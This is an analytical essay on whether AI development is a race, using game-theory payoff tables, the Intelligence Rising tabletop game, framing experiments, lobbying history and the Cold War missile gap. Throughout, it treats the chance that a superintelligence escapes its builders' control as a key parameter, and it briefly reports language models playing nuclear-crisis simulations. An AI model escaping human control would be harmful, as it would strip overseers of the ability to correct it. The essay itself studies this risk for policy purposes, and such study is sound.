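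In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played out nuclear crises, and the results also depended on the set-up. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its games without a deadline and 33% with one, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins to 75%. Simulations like these can show how AI agents behave and are a cheap way to try out an experiment before running it with people, but they are weak evidence about what the companies that build the agents will do.

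### Role-playing the race

A tabletop game called *Intelligence Rising* gives players far more freedom than any of these experiments. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games they ran between 2020 and 2024. Four teams, usually of two or three people, play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, the teams choose their actions before seeing what the others have done, and can keep some actions secret. They can negotiate, spy, sign treaties, go to war or invest in research. A team that reaches the most advanced AI rolls dice to find out whether that AI is safe.

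Some of what happened fits the simplest race models. Companies told governments how important safety was, then put off their own safety work until the end. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly gave the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to delay. No team delayed because of safety concerns, although many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to.

Other behaviour doesn't fit the models. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and one failure was enough to cause a bad ending, so the danger didn't come only from a single winner. In quite a few games the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, usually as part of a bloc of a government and its companies. The standard model doesn't let a losing team attack. If it did, a large lead could be dangerous, whereas in the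 public-information version it allows the leader to be careful.

Teams rarely agreed to slow down. When they did, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one with substantial research capacity defected. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's result that hidden progress undermines pacing. Games went better when states coordinated early, built trust and agreed on ways to verify compliance. Pausing before developing the most advanced AI also often prevented a catastrophe, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues call such caution "perhaps less realistic".

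These are the impressions of three people who designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper. Facilitators also decide the outcomes of many of the players' actions, so the consequences of an attack partly reflect the facilitators' beliefs about the world. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games.

The format may encourage players to race at the end. Because a session has to finish, they know roughly when the last turn is coming and can break promises in it without being punished. They also lose nothing outside the game if its world ends badly. Real labs have delayed training for weeks, as Anthropic did in November 2026, but none has yet faced the choice the facilitators gave their players.

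## Does calling it a race make it one?

Fernández Domingos and Han told the players in their experiment that they were competing for "technological supremacy". Labs and governments often hear similar language. Researchers use the term "race framing" for describing AI development as a race that someone must win. Critics argue that this framing is self-fulfilling.

Calling AI development a race makes it one only if belief in a race changes what people do, and those changes bring the race about. This hasn't happened if the belief stays false or if the race would have happened anyway.

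### When belief can start a race

Suppose two labs can each pace or race. The payoffs to one of them might follow either of these patterns:

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 3 | 4 |
| It paces and its rival races | 0 | 0 |
| It races and its rival paces | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab earns more by racing whatever its rival does (5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, 1 instead of 0 if the rival races). The lab's best choice therefore doesn't depend on what it believes about its rival, so in this model talking about a race can't start or prevent one.

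In the assurance game, a lab's best choice is to do what its rival does. If a lab thinks its rival will race with probability p, its expected payoff is 4(1 − p) from pacing and 3(1 − p) + 2p from racing, so racing is better when p is above one third.

Suppose each lab puts the chance that its rival will race, p, at 25%. Pacing has an expected payoff of 3 and racing 2.75, so both pace. Then a speech or a rumour raises one lab's estimate to 40%. Its expected payoff is now 2.4 from pacing and 2.6 from racing, so it races. Its rival sees this and races too. Each ends up with 2 instead of 4, and the first lab now has proof that its rival is racing. Although only one lab's estimate rose at first, both labs' estimates have to fall before the race can stop.

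Calling AI development a race can therefore create one only where the payoffs resemble those of an assurance game, as they do for the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the hazard is between 5% and 15%.

### Which game is AI development?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, offers a two-sided model for telling whether AI development is a race. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gets W and the other loses W. With probability q, the side that builds it loses control, and both sides lose D. If both try to build it, each is equally likely to finish first.

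Building while the rival holds back is worth (1 − q)W − qD. This is negative, so restraint can be stable, when

q > W/(W + D)

Below that value the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it the game is an assurance game, which the essay calls a stag hunt. The dividing line is 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The essay is a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that a treaty couldn't work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but Ash thinks building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so nobody would be left to retaliate against a cheat. Under the formula, though, a side that expects to lose control of its own AI has no reason to cheat, even if nobody could punish it.

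Crossing the line makes mutual restraint possible, but it can still take a lot of trust. The table below uses the essay's payoffs to show how much, assuming that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. It gives the highest probability that the rival will race at which a side should still hold back.

| Chance that the winner loses control | Losing the race is as bad as winning is good | Losing is three times as bad | Losing is as bad as losing control |
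|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | always race | always race | always race |
| 15% | 37% | 23% | 11% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% | 20% |
| 30% | 74% | 59% | 36% |
| 50% | 89% | 80% | 62% |

The essay correctly points out that fear of losing can never turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but the fear can still change what a government should do. If the chance of losing control is 20%, a government that thinks its rival is 30% likely to race should hold back in the first two columns and race in the last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) "the free world's very survival will be at stake". A reader who believes this moves to the last column without learning anything new about China's actions.

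It is uncertain where real leaders sit in the table. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. The dividing line is at about 10% if D is nine times W. One reader objected that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning far more than that ratio implies. Such a leader could be in a prisoner's dilemma at risks that would make a more cautious leader hold back.

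The essay also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Its author replied to another reader that, without this assumption, holding back can be best whatever the rival does. Suppose both sides always deploy what they build, each AI fails independently, and D is nine times W. A side should then hold back even against a racing rival once q is above about 11%, and beliefs about the rival would matter only when q is between 10% and 11%. If the losing side deploys only half the time, that range widens to 10% to 22%. When q is above the range in either case, race framing could still persuade leaders to race, but they would be making a mistake even if the rival was racing.

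Grace compares AI to a race between cities to drag enormous wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can. Each horse might hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city can't tell which by watching other cities pull hard. Grace objects that people then use "we have to win" to excuse imposing heavy burdens on others and not trying to coordinate. Whether either excuse holds depends on the incentives, but the usual evidence is only that people are hurrying.

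The two-lab example shows why that evidence is so weak. Two labs racing in a prisoner's dilemma look the same as two labs racing in an assurance game. Their behavior would differ only if each lab could reliably see that the other had slowed down, because then the labs in the assurance game would stop racing.

### The argument reaches Washington

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were among the first to separate the dangers of a race from the dangers of talking about one. They finished the paper in November 2017, a few months after China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. They warned that both a race and talk of one could encourage corner-cutting on safety or raise the risk of conflict, and they looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI.

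Others soon blurred the distinction between a race narrative and a real race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites the paper and concludes that a race makes precautions less likely, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". The harm may be similar, but the remedies differ. Better information about rivals can end a race based on a mistaken belief, but a prisoner's dilemma continues until someone changes the payoffs.

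In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh took a harder line in the essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the core of this position: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." On this view, the strong version of the US-China race story is told almost only in the West, often by people who profit from it, and the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the same claim in the title of *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

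Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the fullest account of how the story spread, drawing on research its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two colleagues. It cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to compete. One official decided that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts.

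Governments can agree that there is a race with China and still choose opposite policies. The Biden administration cited the race to justify keeping advanced chips out of China, which Anthropic still favours. The Trump administration has cited it to justify selling American technology as widely as possible, and Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing.

A company that profits from a claim may still believe it, and the claim may be true. Transformer has an interest of its own, which its article discloses. Its main funder also paid for some of the think tanks that the article says spread the idea of a race to AGI in the Biden years.

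Its evidence on China is more useful for judging whether the belief is true. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI across the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions exploring "development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that do want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also concludes that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and advises the United States not to provoke it into doing so.

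A mistaken belief about China could change whether the United States builds superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to build it and sees a 10% chance of losing control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. If it put China's chance at 5% and its other views stayed the same, it would hold back.

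Race framing can also change what the rival believes. In 2024 Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman argue that such statements give China and Russia good reason to see an American project as a threat to their survival, and perhaps to attack it before it is finished. Arbel and Tokson describe the same pattern as a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures look aggressive to the other. They borrow the word "hyperstition" for a belief that comes true because people act on it.

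Direct evidence that this has happened in China is thin. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan in the summer of 2025. The plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", and one Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. That is a single remark, but it describes the effect the theory predicts.

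### A case against regulation

Race framing can make AI development less safe even if nobody in China hears it, because it gives American politicians a reason to reject rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that a country should drop constraints on its own developers because outrunning its adversary matters most, and finds versions of this view in both the United States and China.

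Even in a true prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs create the race, calling it a race can block a policy that would end it. In the first game above, a fine of more than 2 for racing would make pacing the better choice whatever the rival did. If a lobbyist defeats the fine by pointing to the race, both labs keep racing and get 1 each instead of 3.

Companies have used the argument this way repeatedly, according to Transformer:

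- In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
- OpenAI's submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.
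- In 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

It is hard to tell how often the argument worked. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main objection was that it targeted the largest models rather than the riskiest uses. Arbel and Tokson describe advertisements that promoted a ten-year ban on state AI laws with the line "we can't let China get the upper hand", but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

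The argument seems to have had more effect inside the government. Trump repealed Biden's safety reporting rules on taking office, and the White House made winning the race the purpose of its AI policy. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the terms of the table above, Hegseth judges losing the race to be worse than losing control, and he has the power to act on that judgment. Arbel and Tokson also suspect that the race gives labs an excuse for neglecting safety they would have neglected anyway. If so, the race framing obscures a cause of the neglect without contributing to it.

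### Models that teach a race

Economists and sociologists call a theory performative when people's use of it makes the world more like the theory. A race model could do this if leaders concluded from it that racing was the only sensible move.

Suppose two governments are in the assurance game, but their advisers tell them it is the prisoner's dilemma. Each concludes that it should race whatever the other does. Both race, each gets 2 instead of 4, and the advisers can cite the result as confirmation of their model.

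The economist Ariel Rubinstein argues that game theorists "have a duty to control the message" the wider public gets from game theory, and that most students start a course believing that the theory describes how people actually play. That belief is a problem when a minister holds it about a game-theory model of AI.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote for policymakers at RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US government. In their game, two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that develops normally against an accelerating rival comes first with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Accelerating alone is therefore worth an extra

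g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If g is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If g is smaller than c, there are two stable outcomes, and a country should develop normally if it thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is below 1 − g/c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, g is 2. At c = 1, both countries accelerate. At c = 4, each should develop normally unless it thinks its rival is more likely than not to accelerate.

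The title names only the more pessimistic of the two cases, so someone who read no further would conclude that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the report, which is balanced, the outcome depends on how both countries perceive the risks and rewards. Abraham and colleagues also extend the game to repeated rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier to sustain when that chance is low, because the players have more future gains to protect. Telling leaders that AGI is imminent can therefore make them less willing to cooperate, even if it doesn't lower their opinion of their rivals.

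Katzke and Futerman call their game a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game, but their payoff table doesn't describe one. It gives 2 to a state that holds back while its rival races and 0 to the rival, so holding back would be best whatever the rival did. Their argument needs these two payoffs swapped. With that correction, a state should race only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is above 89%.

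Race models may still have had little influence compared with essays, lobbying and intelligence briefings. Transformer lists RAND among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China, but it describes influence through people and policy ideas and gives no example of an official persuaded by a formal model.

### Renaming a game in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested whether a name alone can change how people play. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, ran a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds with American college students, and again with Israeli pilots and their instructors. Some players were told it was the "Wall Street Game" and others the "Community Game", but the rules and payoffs were the same. *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game* reports that the students were more than twice as likely to cooperate under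 the community name. People who knew the players could not predict who would cooperate, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the name.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player's beliefs about what the partner will do shouldn't matter, so the players probably cared about more than money. With the same payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, if cheating a cooperative partner causes guilt worth 3 points, cheating yields 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. The player is now in an assurance game, and should cooperate if the chance that the partner will cheat is below one half. A friendly name for the game can lower the player's estimate of that chance. *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* (Goerg, 2020) describes this explanation, in which the name helps players settle on one of several equilibria.

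The rival explanation is that a competitive name makes people greedier. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold et al., 2023) sets out both explanations. *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) compared a "Community Game" with a "Stock Market Game" and again found more cooperation under the community name. But the difference vanished when only one of the two players controlled her own move, and also when the players moved in turn. If the name changed how greedy players were, it should still have had an effect in those versions. Players there have less to guess about what their partner will do, so the result suggests that the name changes beliefs. *Investigating Dishonesty*, which reviews these studies, reports that names made no difference in one set of dictator games, where one player divides some money and has no partner's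 move to predict. A later study with a politically worded dictator game did find an effect.

The direction of the effect is less dependable. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players in a repeated game contributed more to the group when the game was called the Wall Street Game. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for what players expected of each other. A name seems to affect players through what it leads them to expect of their partners, which can vary from one group to another.

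None of these experiments is about AI, and the players knew almost nothing about each other, so the name of the game was one of their few clues to what the others would do. Lab leaders have met their rivals, hired their staff and read their published research, so calling the contest a race should change their expectations much less. The experiments are more relevant where rivals can't see what each other is doing. If the name stops mattering once one player can see the other's move, race framing should do the most damage between governments that know little about each other's projects, or between labs that hide their strongest models. In that case, the outside evaluators that Fudenberg and Koh recommend for detecting cheating would also leave less room for rumours.

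### The missile gap

In the Cold War, belief in a race came before much of the race itself. Khrushchev's boasts had encouraged American fear of Soviet missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In 1961 the Americans learned that they were ahead, with 40 long-range missiles to the Soviets' 4.

The American force still grew to more than 1,000 later in the 1960s. The race became real as the Soviet Union, which had barely competed in 1960, built up its own force, which had surpassed the American one by 1972.

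This looks like a self-fulfilling belief, but the timing doesn't quite fit the simplest version of the theory. If the Americans were building only because they thought they were behind, they should have stopped when the intelligence improved in 1961. In an essay for the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), the historian of war Sir Lawrence Freedman argues that domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as much as real strategic need does, which may explain why the Americans kept building. A president who has promised more missiles, and companies with orders to build them, still have reasons to continue after the intelligence improves. The theory may also explain less than it seems to, since crises over Berlin and Cuba in 1961 and 1962 gave both countries other reasons to arm.

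If Freedman is right, a mistaken belief about China gets harder to correct the longer people act on it. The AI industry already has long-term computing contracts, political funds and military customers that depend on continued competition.

### The rivalry that exists anyway

Much of the competition between labs, including for customers, researchers and chips, would remain if everybody stopped using the word "race". Even Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy, such as China's plan to lead in AI by 2030. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI.

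Some analysts think the race between governments is just as real. In a working paper for the Hoover Institution (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. *The Great AI Game*, published by the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, calls the contest "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, though not for anyone else. That description fits recent years badly, because the lead has changed and rivals have copied each other quickly, but runaway self-improvement could make it true.

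Actions can also provoke a rival without any rhetoric. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American limits on technology exports lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, perhaps over Taiwan. China would have reason to respond to the loss of advanced chips whatever Washington called its policy. But officials adopted those limits partly because they believed a race to AGI was under way, so the effects of the rhetoric and the actions are hard to separate.

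The claim that China isn't racing rests on published plans, spending and the lack of a central computing project, so it doesn't rule out a secret effort. Katzke and Futerman think hiding one would be very difficult, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. The absence of evidence for a secret effort is therefore fairly informative today, but it would be less so if someone found a way to build superintelligence with much less computing power.

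Calling the situation a race can also help to end it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 said they needed outside help because of "intense competitive pressure", and the lab leaders who endorsed a slowdown in September made a similar case. In an assurance game, a rival who publicly says "none of us wants this" gives the others reason to think it is less likely to race. Katzke and Futerman call such statements a weak form of commitment, since the speaker risks only embarrassment by breaking one. In the two-lab example, though, a lab's estimate of the chance that its rival will race has to fall only from 40% to just under 33% to change what the lab should do.

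In his September essay, Amodei argued that American labs and the government should work together to slow competition among the labs, but that competition with China meant the slowdown couldn't last longer than the American lead. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China's aims, the slowdown could last longer than Amodei allows.
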